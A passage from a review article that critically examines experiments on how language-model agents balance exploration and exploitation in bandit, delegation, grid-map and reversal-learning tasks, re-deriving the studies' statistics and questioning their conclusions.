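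In the first condition, both planets gave a reward with probability 0.25. The models almost always chose X, the first option, in round one. At temperature zero, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after an unrewarded round only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 9% of the time. In at least 90% of its runs, each model made 80% or more of its visits to a single planet. People in an earlier experiment had divided their choices about evenly.

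Wang and colleagues conclude that the models turn a small preference for the first option into a stubborn policy. Their figures are better evidence for the stubbornness than for the preference. Gemini chose X 61% of the time at temperature zero, but the other two models' average preference was too small to distinguish from none, so many of their runs must have settled on Y. Plausibly, the order of the names determines which option an agent tries first, and it then sticks with one option based on the first payouts.

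This stubbornness did not lower the models' expected rewards, because every way of choosing between two equal planets has an expected total of 25. In the second condition, X gave a reward with probability 0.75 and Y with probability 0.25. At temperature zero the models chose X on 95% to 98% of visits, and Gemini collected 74.2 rewards, compared with the 75 expected from always choosing X. The researchers criticise the models for rarely checking Y again, but under fixed odds a visit to Y yields half a reward less on average than a visit to X, and it reveals little once X has a long winning record.

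The prompt named the better planet, X, first, so the models' habit of starting with the first-named planet led them to it. The experiment had no condition in which X was the worse planet, so it shows that these models stick to an option, but not how often they get stuck on a bad one.

Raising the temperature made the models less likely to repeat a choice, but it didn't make them explore well. At the highest setting, Gemini left a planet after 51% of its losses and 32% of its wins, and its total fell by 24 rewards to about 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but only about 2% of the answers were invalid, which can directly account for at most two of the lost rewards. Most of the loss must come from the extra visits to Y.

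They also fitted a standard learning model to the choices. The agent holds a value V for each planet and, after each visit, updates that planet's value by V ← V + A(r − V), where r is the reward and A the learning rate. The probability of choosing Y is 1/(1 + e^(−τ(V_Y − V_X))), so a high τ means the agent nearly always picks the planet with the higher value. The fits gave a low A, between 0.09 and 0.22 for equal planets, and a τ of almost exactly 5.

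The researchers interpreted this as slow learning combined with near-deterministic choice. However, 5 is the highest value of τ they allowed. At that value, an agent that values one planet 0.25 more than the other would still choose the lower-valued one 22% of the time, far more often than DeepSeek or Gemini switched. The formula has no term for repeating the last choice, which may be what the models were doing. Wang and colleagues list such a term among their proposed extensions.

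The result's main limitation is that the harness accepted only a single token, roughly one short word, as the answer, so the models had no room to reason.

### What thinking changes

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how much the models could reason and had data from people on the same task. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with and without written reasoning. They also tested o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, which produce a hidden or visible train of thought before they answer. They could adjust the amount of thinking in o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

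The task with fixed odds had two arms and ten rounds, and 45 people had played it. By simple counts, the players differed little. People chose the arm with the better record 89% of the time, UCB 91%, and the models between 84% and 96%. Their regret differed by at most about one wrong choice.

To see how the players explored, the researchers fitted a formula in which the probability of choosing arm k is proportional to

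exp(β × [Qₖ + φSₖ + ρ × repeatₖ])

Here Qₖ is the arm's estimated value, Sₖ is the uncertainty about it, and repeatₖ is 1 if the player chose the arm last time and 0 otherwise. People use both random and directed exploration. A low β means random exploration, which spreads choices without regard to what the player needs to know. A high φ means directed exploration, which favours the arm the player knows least about, as UCB does.

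The models without reasoning showed more random exploration and less directed exploration than people did. Written reasoning increased directed exploration in all three. More thinking had the same effect in o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and o3-mini at its high setting exceeded the human level. Changing the temperature made no systematic difference.

When Zhang and colleagues extended the task to 300 rounds, the models that used more advanced reasoning came close to UCB's regret. Results were less uniform on a second measure, which estimates how quickly the randomness in an agent's choices fades as it gains experience with an arm. The best rate in theory is 0.5. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored near zero, so their choices were about as random at the end as at the start. Thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.29 to 0.39. o3-mini scored above 0.5, which means it settled on an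 arm too early.

The task is also forgiving. The true averages of the two arms typically differ by about 11 points, while the noise in a single reward has a standard deviation of about three. Trying each arm once puts them in the wrong order only about 10% of the time. In the five-button room, when each button is pressed once, another button beats the best one at least 35% of the time. Matching UCB on the two-armed task therefore doesn't show that a model would return to a good option after bad luck.

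### Choosing between two colleagues

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents nearly all the help that had worked for GPT-4. An agent had to pass simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers, A and B, which answered correctly with fixed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The prompt in every round included each peer's number of attempts and success rate, an instruction to reason carefully, and a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. The researchers ran each model (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5) 30 times, with 50 rounds per run.

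All three tended to send almost every question to a single peer, which was A in many runs and B in many others. The agent usually settled on that peer within the first few rounds and then stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. UCB's runs clustered around a moderate preference for A.

A gap of 0.1 is hard to detect in 50 rounds, so an agent can end up with the worse peer without making a mistake. Even after 25 questions to each peer, B would have the better record about one time in five. An agent that sends every question to B loses only five correct answers on average. The researchers compared the models only with UCB, but Greedy would also produce runs at both extremes, so following the early leader could be enough to explain the result.

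The early commitment is harder to justify when the peers differ more. The researchers also varied A's success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 while keeping B's at 0.5. With A at 0.1, Qwen still sent nearly everything to A in many runs, which yields about 20 fewer correct answers than the 25 B would have given. GPT-5 spread its choices more widely than the other two models in several settings, but it still often ended near one extreme. Choi and colleagues call insufficient exploration a structural limitation rather than a matter of capability, but GPT-5's broader spread suggests that capability has some effect.

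A further test, run on Qwen but not GPT-5, used peers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen favoured the worse peer in the last ten rounds of 50% of runs. This fell to 23% when the prompt contained the UCB formula, and to zero when a calculator supplied the UCB scores and Qwen only had to choose. So this small model could follow a good rule when the scores were calculated for it, but it couldn't reliably carry out the rule by itself.

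### When the names carry a hint

Unlike a conventional algorithm, a language model can't ignore what its options are called, and the names can also lead it to commit early to one option. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B on three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. It adapted its prompt from the one that had worked for GPT-4, with a summary of past rewards and room to reason.

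Regret ran from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. UCB scored 0.15. When the options had random codes for names, Gemini also scored 0.15 and Qwen scored 0.15 or 0.16, depending on the story in the prompt. OLMo scored between 0.29 and 0.47.

The researchers then named the options "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". When the names were accurate, regret was mostly close to zero, lower than UCB's. When the names of the best and worst options were swapped, Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90 and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1. A score of 1 means OLMo chose the worst option in every round of every run. Gemini's regret was at most 0.27 with these swapped names, but misleading names raised it to 0.56 in a clothing recommendation task, where the names relied on general knowledge.

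Trusting a name is often sensible, since names outside the laboratory usually mean something, but the agent fails by not taking a round or two to check. Warning the models that names may mislead led them to try slightly more options. Also telling them to explore had a much larger effect, although the benefit varied by model, and it usually made the agents do worse when the names were true.

The models also explored much more when all the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the options were the same. Negative rewards may therefore explain some of the exploration that Zhang and colleagues measured, because their options had average rewards centred on zero and so often gave negative ones. However, they tested different models.

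Austin and colleagues ran each condition ten times. Their main regret figures come from a version without noise, where trying each option once reveals the best one for certain. Gemini's success with neutral names therefore shows that it will try three options, but not whether it would try a good option again after a poor first result.

### Are the failures artefacts of the prompt?

Researchers could be causing these failures by giving models a raw list of results, forbidding them to reason or happening to choose a wording that makes them do badly. The table shows how far this objection applies to each experiment. Its last column gives the chance that a worse option is ahead of the best one after each option has been tried once.

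| Experiment | Newest models | History | Reasoning | Chance of a misleading start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, five buttons | GPT-4 | Raw or summary | With and without | 35% |
| Choi and colleagues, 0.6 against 0.5 | GPT-5 | Summary | Yes | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, two arms | o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 | Raw | With and without | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues, unequal planets | GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5, DeepSeek | Raw | No | 6% |
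| Austin and colleagues, no noise | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Summary | Yes | 0% |

The objection is strongest against the planet game, where a one-token answer rules out deliberation. It also partly applies to the five-button room, because GPT-4 did explore there with the right prompt. It fails against the delegation experiment, where GPT-5 had a summary, a hint and space to reason, but still committed early in many runs.

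Reasoning does not reliably fix the problem either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes agents that choose batches of laboratory experiments, a much richer task than a bandit. Reasoning models often wrote that they intended to explore, but this stated intention did not correlate with how novel or rare their chosen experiments were. Allowing the models to reason strengthened their bias towards what they had already tried. A tool that estimated uncertainty brought their choices closer to their intentions.

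The objection also has a limit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a summary is easy to write for five buttons but hard to write when there are many options or their value depends on the situation. In those cases, an agent may try each option only once or twice, so a list of averages is hardly shorter than the raw record. Even if using a raw history is an avoidable flaw in a bandit experiment, agents may normally have to rely on one in real work.

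The experiments suggest that premature commitment has become less common since 2024 but still occurs. It is rarest when a model can reason before answering, the options have neutral names and early results seldom mislead. It remains common when a model must answer immediately, and it returns when the names suggest a wrong choice. The hardest case, in which the best option starts badly and the agent has to return to it, has been tested least on new models. GPT-5 is the strongest model in any of these bandit tests, and a limited search found no comparable results for the largest reasoning models of late 2026.

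## Experiments that test exploring and exploiting separately

An agent that keeps pressing the wrong button may have stopped exploring too soon, or it may have tried every button often enough and then misread the results. A bandit score doesn't distinguish these failures, because the agent's own choices produce the data it learns from. For example, when GPT-4 saw a raw list of results in the five-button room, it often didn't choose the button with the highest average, which could have been exploration or bad arithmetic.

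Richer tasks have the same problem. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave models several interactive tasks with a limited number of moves, and simple explore-then-exploit programs beat the models on all of them. In one task, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden landscape by asking for the height at chosen spots. The scores showed only that the models did badly, so the researchers had to read individual runs of Qwen2.5-7B to see that it often found a minor peak early and used most of its remaining moves on nearby points.

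### Ways to separate the two abilities

One method, used in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025), is to divide the reward an agent missed into an exploration part and an exploitation part after the task ends. This requires calculating how much the agent could have earned by using its discoveries perfectly. Suppose a task offers 100 points, and the agent earned 60 but could have earned 70 from what it discovered. It lost 30 points to poor exploration and 10 to poor exploitation. Most of the models tested explored weakly, though those that reasoned better tended to explore better.

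Another method gives exploring and exploiting to different agents. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a model first explores a text-based world without knowing what the task will be. The same model, Qwen3-4B, then always attempts the task using what the explorer found, so any difference in success comes from the exploring. Qwen3-4B sometimes did worse after bad exploration than after none. When Qwen3-4B was itself the explorer, reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks reduced its coverage of the worlds' checkpoints from 28.5% to 18.8%.

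*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) separates exploring from exploiting most cleanly. Harris and Slivkins had both worked on the five-button experiment. This time they gave the model only one of the two jobs and either removed the other or left it to a standard algorithm.

### Reading a finished record

To test exploitation, the researchers generated the whole history themselves. The simplest version has five buttons, and the prompt lists the reward each button gave in every round, so the model has nothing left to explore. It has to name the button with the highest average so far.

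GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed to pick the option with the highest average, and did worse when the list was longer or the top two averages were closer. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes at any length or gap. Some of GPT-4's apparently poor exploration was therefore probably an inability to read a raw record. GPT-5-mini's perfect score shows that it can work out which average is highest when the prompt tells it to pick that option, but not that it would do so without the instruction.

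In a contextual bandit, the best action depends on the situation, so knowing each action's overall average reward is not enough. Suppose a screen shows a number z between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely. The blue button pays 0.8z + 0.1 on average, and the green one pays −0.5z − 0.1. Blue has the higher overall average, but green is better whenever z is below about −0.15, so an agent that always presses blue is wrong 42% of the time.

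Harris and Slivkins drew such formulas at random, added noise, and showed the model a history of screens and rewards followed by a new screen. They varied the number of buttons, how many numbers were on the screen, and the length of the history. Their benchmark was linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to each button's past rewards and picks the button with the highest prediction.

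Even GPT-4 did well on small cases, and it was nearly perfect with two buttons, one number and 50 rounds. With two buttons and two numbers, GPT-5 models generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size, and all models got worse as the task grew. Their loss to regression means little here, because the rewards followed a linear formula and the models weren't told this.

A puzzle described in words allowed a fairer comparison between the models and regression. A room contains an animal, a tool, some food, an item on a table and a coloured button, and the model chooses among five actions. Using a key usually gives a good reward if there is a chest on the table, but not if there is also a bear in the room. Pressing the button gives a good reward only when its colour matches the time of day, for example green in the morning. No linear formula captures these rules, and regression picked the best action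 only about 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o still did clearly worse than regression. The researchers suggest that the models understood the words but struggled with the numerical rewards, because they had to choose a method of analysis and then carry it out correctly.

### What summaries and a code interpreter changed

Long histories may not fit into a prompt at all, so Harris and Slivkins tried three ways of shortening them:

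- The nearest-cases method keeps only the past rounds whose situations most resemble the new one.
- Clustering groups similar situations and reports each button's average reward in each group.
- The combined method clusters first, then keeps only the groups closest to the new situation.

With two buttons, two numbers and 4,000 rounds, GPT-4 was right about 80% to 90% of the time when given these summaries, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to between 60% and 85% when it also reasoned in writing. Reasoning had helped models explore in several of the earlier bandit experiments, so its effect seems to depend on the task.

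The gains were smaller on a larger task with five buttons, five numbers and 1,000 rounds. GPT-4o did barely better than guessing with clustering, and reached about 50% with the nearest cases and about 60% with the combined method. Regression did much better than all three.

A further test, using film ratings, gave the model 200 past rounds and had it recommend one of 20 films to a new user. The table gives the average rating out of 5 across 500 users.

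| What the prompt contained | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| Nearest 10 cases | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| 10 clusters | 2.45 | 2.59 |
| Nearest 5 of 40 clusters | 3.57 | 3.65 |

Regression scored 4.06. With the ten nearest cases as the summary, the small GPT-5-nano did as well as GPT-5.2, so the choice of summary mattered more than the choice of model. A summary of ten broad averages led to worse results than no summary, probably because such averages hide the differences in taste that a recommendation depends on.

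The code interpreter let a model write and run Python programs. It greatly improved the results of GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the small numerical task, where GPT-4 with the interpreter did better than GPT-5.2 without it. It also raised the cost of the GPT-4 experiment from a few dollars to about $70 and the running time from under five minutes to more than six hours. On the puzzle in words, GPT-4o did worse with the interpreter than in any other configuration.

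These interpreter results are the most dated. The researchers didn't test any GPT-5 model with an interpreter because they couldn't give those models tools at the time. An agent that can run code could fit the regression itself, but it's unclear whether a current model would do so unprompted. The GPT-5 models were also too expensive and slow for the larger numerical tests, so the poor results with five buttons and five numbers come from GPT-4o and smaller models.

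### Proposing what to try

To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins gave the model a huge set of options with meaningful names and asked it for a short list of candidates, without showing it any rewards. The bandit algorithm UCB then ran for 1,000 rounds on only that list, and the model's score was the expected reward UCB collected.

One set of options was 1,682 films. The model didn't know the user's taste, so it had to choose a list likely to include a film the user would enjoy. Out of a maximum reward of 1,000, ten films picked by Mistral-7B led to a total of 735, compared with 672 for ten picked by Qwen-2.5 and 570 for ten random films. With 19 films, the totals were 675 for Mistral-7B, 678 for Qwen-2.5, and 617 for a list with one random film from each genre.

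The models clearly beat these baselines, but both baselines are weak. Neither uses the fact that some films are liked by almost everyone, which a language model learns from its training text. A comparison with a fixed list of the best-rated films would have tested whether the models do more than recommend popular films. Telling the models to ignore popularity made little difference, though they may not have been able to comply. Most of the rewards are also estimates, since the dataset has only 100,000 real ratings for about 1.6 million pairs of users and films. When the researchers estimated the missing ratings with a different method, Qwen's lead over the genre list shrank from 61 points to 36.

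In another test, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and suggested titles. Each suggestion's reward was its similarity in meaning to the real title, measured by a separate language model, with 1 for a perfect match. For papers on general relativity, five suggestions had an average reward of 0.68. GPT-4o scored 0.36 when given only the field, and a search program that picked relevant but varied titles from other papers scored 0.40. The papers were newer than the model's training data, so it could not have memorised their titles.

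However, a single suggestion scored 0.63, so most of the success came from writing one good title, which is closer to summarising than to exploring. The same models and others also answered open-ended philosophical questions, scoring around 0.5 to 0.6, while random choice scored below 0.1. All these exploration tests used Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-3 or GPT-4o, so they don't show how well GPT-5 models propose candidates.

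### Counting wasted moves on a hidden map

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified each move an agent made instead of testing exploring and exploiting in separate tasks. (They are a different group from the Park and colleagues who studied regret.) Their agent moves through a grid one cell at a time. It sees its position and the directions open to it, but learns what a cell contains only by entering it.

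Some cells contain tasks, one of which is the goal the agent has to complete. A task may require others first, as tomato pasta requires pasta and sauce. When the agent finds a task, it learns which tasks come before and after it, but not where they are. If the agent reaches a task before completing the tasks it requires, it has to come back later. The tasks have random four-character names, so general knowledge doesn't help.

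A task is pending when the agent has found it and met its requirements but not yet completed it. The kind of error depends on what the agent could usefully do:

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is pending | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The goal is pending | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are pending and no unvisited cells remain | The pending tasks | Exploitation error |
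| Other tasks are pending and unvisited cells remain | Either | Both |

A move is wasted if it neither enters a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to at least one. This rule alone would let an agent walk back and forth forever between two destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. The researchers therefore also keep a "stale score" for each stretch without progress:

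S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of separate loops in the agent's path, e counts crossings of the same connection beyond the second, and n counts visits to the same cell beyond the second. When there are several useful destinations, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor and steps up, back, down and back commits its first error on the fourth step, because that step is its third visit to the middle. Entering a new cell or completing a pending task resets the count.

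Each final error rate is the corresponding count divided by the number of steps on which that kind of action was required or allowed. Calculating it doesn't require a reference solution. The measure detects aimless movement, but if an agent moves efficiently, it doesn't count it as an error to explore when the agent should have gone to a pending task, or the reverse.

### Why the correlations do not establish cause

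The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The best completed every map. Models with lower exploration error tended to be more successful, and a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of that error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success (R² = 0.947). For exploitation error, the share was less than 1% (R² = 0.006).

These figures don't show that exploration is what needs fixing or that exploitation hardly matters. A model that tracks coordinates well will waste fewer moves and finish more maps, so a common cause could produce the correlation. The setup also creates part of the correlation, because an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found and every wasted move uses up a limited budget. Failure can also raise the error rate. Suppose two agents each waste two of their first 40 moves. One then reaches the goal and stops, with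 an error rate of 5%. The other keeps looking for another 60 moves and wastes half of them, which raises its rate to 32%.

The exploitation figure is low because an agent that never finds a pending task has no chance to handle one badly. Even a very poor agent can therefore have a low exploitation error. Park, Kim and colleagues point this out and warn against ranking agents by the error rates alone.

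Experiments that deliberately change a factor give better evidence. With a prompt to prioritise exploration, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 80% and its exploration error fell from 0.123 to 0.099, according to the study's project page. The paper reports an exploration error of 0.297 at the same 63% success rate, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Each prompt also had only 27 runs, so luck could account for some of the gain.

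Changing the harness produced a larger improvement. The researchers added a running summary to each prompt that listed visited cells, reachable unvisited cells and pending tasks, all of which were already in the agent's history. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 52% to 89%. Much of the apparent failure to explore came from not remembering the map. Exploitation error also fell in both models, from 0.160 to 0.044 in GPT-4.1, so this experiment can't show whether better exploration or better exploitation produced the extra successes.

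More exploration doesn't always help, either. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), seven models ran experiments on simulated organisms to find out what was wrong with them. Across sessions of the same model, running more experiments didn't consistently lead to better diagnoses. Comparing each model with itself removes the differences between models that complicate the grid-map result.

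### Good candidates and enough evidence

Harris and Slivkins conclude that language models are useful for exploring but not that good at exploiting, while results on the grid maps seem to suggest that exploration is what holds agents back. The two studies use "exploration" for different skills. In the first, the model uses background knowledge to list ten promising films, and UCB then decides how often to try each one. The agent on the grid has no such knowledge, so it has to remember where it has been and keep moving into new territory.

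Park, Kim and colleagues tested the effect of meaningful names by replacing the random codes with the steps of a pasta recipe. GPT-4.1 then completed 9 of 20 runs instead of 3 and made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite completed 5 of 20 either way, but with the recipe it made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors. Background knowledge can therefore guide a search, but it's hard to say how reliably from so few runs and such different results.

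Deciding how long to keep gathering evidence is another skill, which neither study tests directly. *CaRT* (2025), which trains models to stop at the right time, treats choosing the next question and deciding when to stop asking as separate problems. An agent can be good at only one of them. Choi and colleagues gave their agents only two options, so the agents didn't need to be good at proposing candidates, but they still committed to one option within a few rounds.

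Agents can also fail to stop when they should. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents using search tools rarely used their own judgments of the evidence to decide when to stop. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, but whether it stopped didn't depend on what it had found. When agents knew their budget, they tended to stop at the deadline. Several then succeeded at least as often as they did under a stopping rule enforced by software, so their success rates hid that they weren't responding to the evidence.

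Even the ability to propose candidates may weaken once an agent has a history of its own. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, reasoning models chose new candidates that were closer to their earlier ones than all but one of the other methods did. Harris and Slivkins avoided this problem by asking the model for the whole list before any results came in. But UCB can then choose only from that list, so it can't find a better option that the model left out.

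## Experiments in which the odds reverse

In the planet game with fixed odds, models that rarely left the better planet collected close to the highest expected amount of gold. The same habit should reduce their gold if the planets swap odds partway through. Psychologists test people for this habit with reversal learning tasks, in which two options swap reward odds without warning and the player has to notice the change from the rewards alone.

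Noticing a reversal is hard when the rewards are noisy, because a loss can come from bad luck or from a reversal. Suppose the better planet gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. A loss is then four times as likely on the worse planet. A player who was 95% sure of being on the better planet should be 83% sure after one loss, 54% after two in a row and 23% after three.

### Two planets and three hidden states

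Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, gave a task of this kind to DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2. It follows up the stubbornness that Wang and colleagues had found under fixed odds. The player chooses planet E or planet V 250 times, and each choice gains or loses 100 gold coins. A hidden state sets the odds:

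| Hidden state | Chance of a gain on E | Chance of a gain on V |
|---|---|---|
| E better | 80% | 20% |
| Tie | 50% | 50% |
| V better | 20% | 80% |

Each run works like this:

1. The run starts with E as the better planet.
2. The software tracks the player's last ten choices in the current state. When at least seven of them match a target planet, the state ends. If that doesn't happen within 16 trials, the state ends anyway.
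3. The target is the better planet. In a tie, it is the planet that was worse in the last unequal state, so a player who stays with its old favourite through a tie has to wait the full 16 trials.
4. In the fixed order, the states follow the cycle E better, tie, V better, and then E better again. In the random order, the next state is one of the other two with equal probability.

The researchers ran each model 200 times in each order. The prompt warned that the better planet might change several times and that even the better one could bring a loss. It also listed every earlier choice and result. The model had to answer with only one letter. Swapping the order of the planets or using other letters made little difference to how the models learned.

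### What the researchers measured

Win-stay is the rate of repeating a choice after a gain, and lose-shift is the rate of changing it after a loss. Wang and colleagues calculated both rates using only neighbouring trials within the same state.

Perseveration is the number of trials in a row, counted from the start of a new unequal state, on which the player chooses the planet that was better in the previous unequal state.

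Post-reversal regret adds up the expected cost, in coins, of wrong choices over the first 20 trials of an unequal state, or fewer if the state ends sooner. A wrong choice lowers the chance of a gain by 0.6, which the researchers report as 60 coins. The true expected cost is 120 coins, because a gain and a loss are 200 coins apart, but the difference doesn't affect comparisons between players. Each choice is compared with the better planet in the current state, so staying with a planet that used to be better counts as a wrong choice.

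| Player | Order | Lose-shift | Perseveration (trials) | Post-reversal regret (coins) | Gains out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.04 | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.04 | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.24 | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.21 | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.24 | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.21 | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
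| People | Not separated | 0.50 | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models repeated their choice after more than 93% of gains. They differed from people mainly after losses. People changed planets after half of their losses, Gemini and GPT-5.2 after fewer than a quarter, and DeepSeek after about one in 25.

Choosing a planet by coin flip on every trial would bring 125 gains on average, because the two planets' odds always add up to 100%. In the fixed order, GPT-5.2 did worse than this and Gemini did about as well. The switching rule partly explains these results, since it ends a state soon after the player finds the better planet but lets it run for 16 trials when the player does badly.

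DeepSeek's 84 gains are harder to explain. In the fixed order, a player who never changed planets would expect at least 100 gains. DeepSeek's regret of 812 coins means it chose wrongly about 13.5 times in an average unequal state, which lasts at most 16 trials. To be wrong that consistently, it must have changed planets at almost exactly the wrong times, which a low lose-shift rate doesn't explain.

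### How often a player should shift

The best lose-shift rate depends on how reliable the feedback is. When feedback is certain, the first loss proves that the odds have reversed, so the best strategy is to shift after every loss. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) reports that in such a task, people shifted after 96% of losses and macaques after 71%.

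While the odds stay fixed at 80% and 20%, a player who always stays after a gain and always shifts after a loss gains less often than one who has settled on the better planet. After its first choice in a state, the shifting player is on the better planet 80% of the time, so its chance of a gain is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.8 for the settled player. But the settled player does worse when the odds reverse, because the shifting player recovers almost at once.

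The states in Wang and colleagues' task are so short that a player who shifted after every loss would make roughly 145 gains, more than any player in the table. The models' tendency not to shift was therefore a weakness in this task, although it could be an advantage in one with hundreds of trials between reversals.

Shifting more often doesn't guarantee a better score, either. In the random order, Gemini's lose-shift rate was less than half that of people, but it collected almost as many gains and had lower regret. Low perseveration can also be misleading. *S1CogBench* (2026) used a card-sorting test in which players match cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice. A model called Laya repeated the old rule in 15% of cases, compared with 29% for Llama, but it was also right less often. Its accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing, and a player who guesses has no old rule to keep following.

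### Why random order raised perseveration and lowered regret

All three models perseverated for longer in the random order than in the fixed one, but they also had less regret and gained more. Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictable changes made the models more persistent, and that a model can behave rigidly and still get better results. The task's design suggests a simpler explanation.

In the fixed order, the better planet changes with each new unequal state. In the random order, the game can go from "E better" to a tie and then back to "E better". Half of the unequal states follow a tie, and half of those have the same better planet as before the tie. So in a quarter of unequal states, the player should keep choosing the planet it favoured before. These choices count as perseveration even though they are correct and have zero regret.

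Consider a player who always needs five trials to change planets after a reversal. In the fixed order its perseveration is 5 and its regret is 5 × 60 = 300 coins. In the random order, this still holds for three quarters of the unequal states. In the remaining quarter, the player makes seven correct choices, which end the state. If V then becomes the better planet, it takes another five trials to change, so the count reaches 12. The averages are

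perseveration = 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 12 = 6.75

regret = 0.75 × 300 = 225

Perseveration has risen by 35% and regret has fallen by 25%, though the player behaves exactly as before. The changes are similar in size for Gemini, whose perseveration rose by 39% and regret fell by 21%, and for GPT-5.2, whose perseveration rose by 49% and regret fell by 20%. DeepSeek's regret fell by 43%, more than this effect alone can produce.

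No state lasts longer than 16 trials, so DeepSeek's averages of 19.6 and 27.4 show that the perseveration count continues after a state ends, as the example assumes. The regret count stops when the state ends. A long run of choices can therefore extend into a later state in which the old favourite is right again, adding to perseveration but not to regret.

The two orders can differ only because there is a tie state. Without it, there would be only one other state to switch to, and the orders would be the same. The performance-triggered switches can't explain the difference on their own, since they apply in both orders.

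Lose-shift is better evidence on whether unpredictability made the models more stubborn, because it doesn't mix trials from different states. It hardly changed for DeepSeek and fell by about 0.03 for the other two models. Even that small drop could come from the repeated states, since a player has more reason to ignore a loss on a planet with a longer winning record. Counting perseveration only after real reversals, and stopping the count at the end of each state, could settle much of the question with the existing data.

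### The model with two learning rates

To find out why players were slow to change, Wang and colleagues fitted a version of the learning model they had used under fixed odds, now with separate learning rates for gains (η₊) and losses (η₋). Each planet's value Q starts at zero. After a result r, which is +1 for a gain and −1 for a loss, the value of the chosen planet changes:

Q ← Q + η₊(r − Q) after a gain

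Q ← Q + η₋(r − Q) after a loss

The choice rule is the same as before, except that β replaces τ as the measure of how closely the player follows the difference in value. The next table uses the fitted numbers to calculate the chance that the player stays on a planet after one loss there and after three in a row. That planet starts with a value of 0.6 and the other with a value of 0. The model estimates come from the fixed order.

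| Player | η₊ | η₋ | β | Stays after one loss | Stays after three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 87% | 83% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 | 80% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 92% | 64% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 31% | 22% |

DeepSeek barely learns from losses, however many there are. Gemini does learn from them, but it favors the higher-valued planet so strongly, even when the difference is small, that it tends to stay until losses have erased that planet's lead. The two models would therefore need different remedies. The finding about DeepSeek is the most secure, since its learning rate for losses stayed at or below 0.03 in every version of the fitted model and its lose-shift rate was just as low.

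Other parameters are harder to interpret because they can compensate for each other. DeepSeek's β rose from 3.3 in the fixed order to 7.5 in the random one, which Wang and colleagues interpret as stronger commitment, but its η₊ fell from 0.42 to 0.14. After a first gain, the chance of repeating the choice depends only on the product β × η₊, which fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. The fitted model therefore predicts slightly less commitment at that point.

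As in the earlier fit, β can also reflect a habit of repeating the last choice. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their parameters as summaries of behaviour, not psychological constants. A good fit wouldn't prove that the formula is right, either. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that a simple rule of repeating choices could predict choices in a reversal task reasonably well. When the same study had Centaur, a language model trained on human choices, play the task itself, Centaur responded weakly to the reversal, and in some runs not at all.

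An extended version of the model also updates the planet the player did not choose, as if that planet had given the opposite result. A parameter κ sets the size of this update, from 0 (no update) to 1 (a full update). Wang and colleagues suggest that a high κ makes a player rigid, because every gain on one planet lowers the value of the other.

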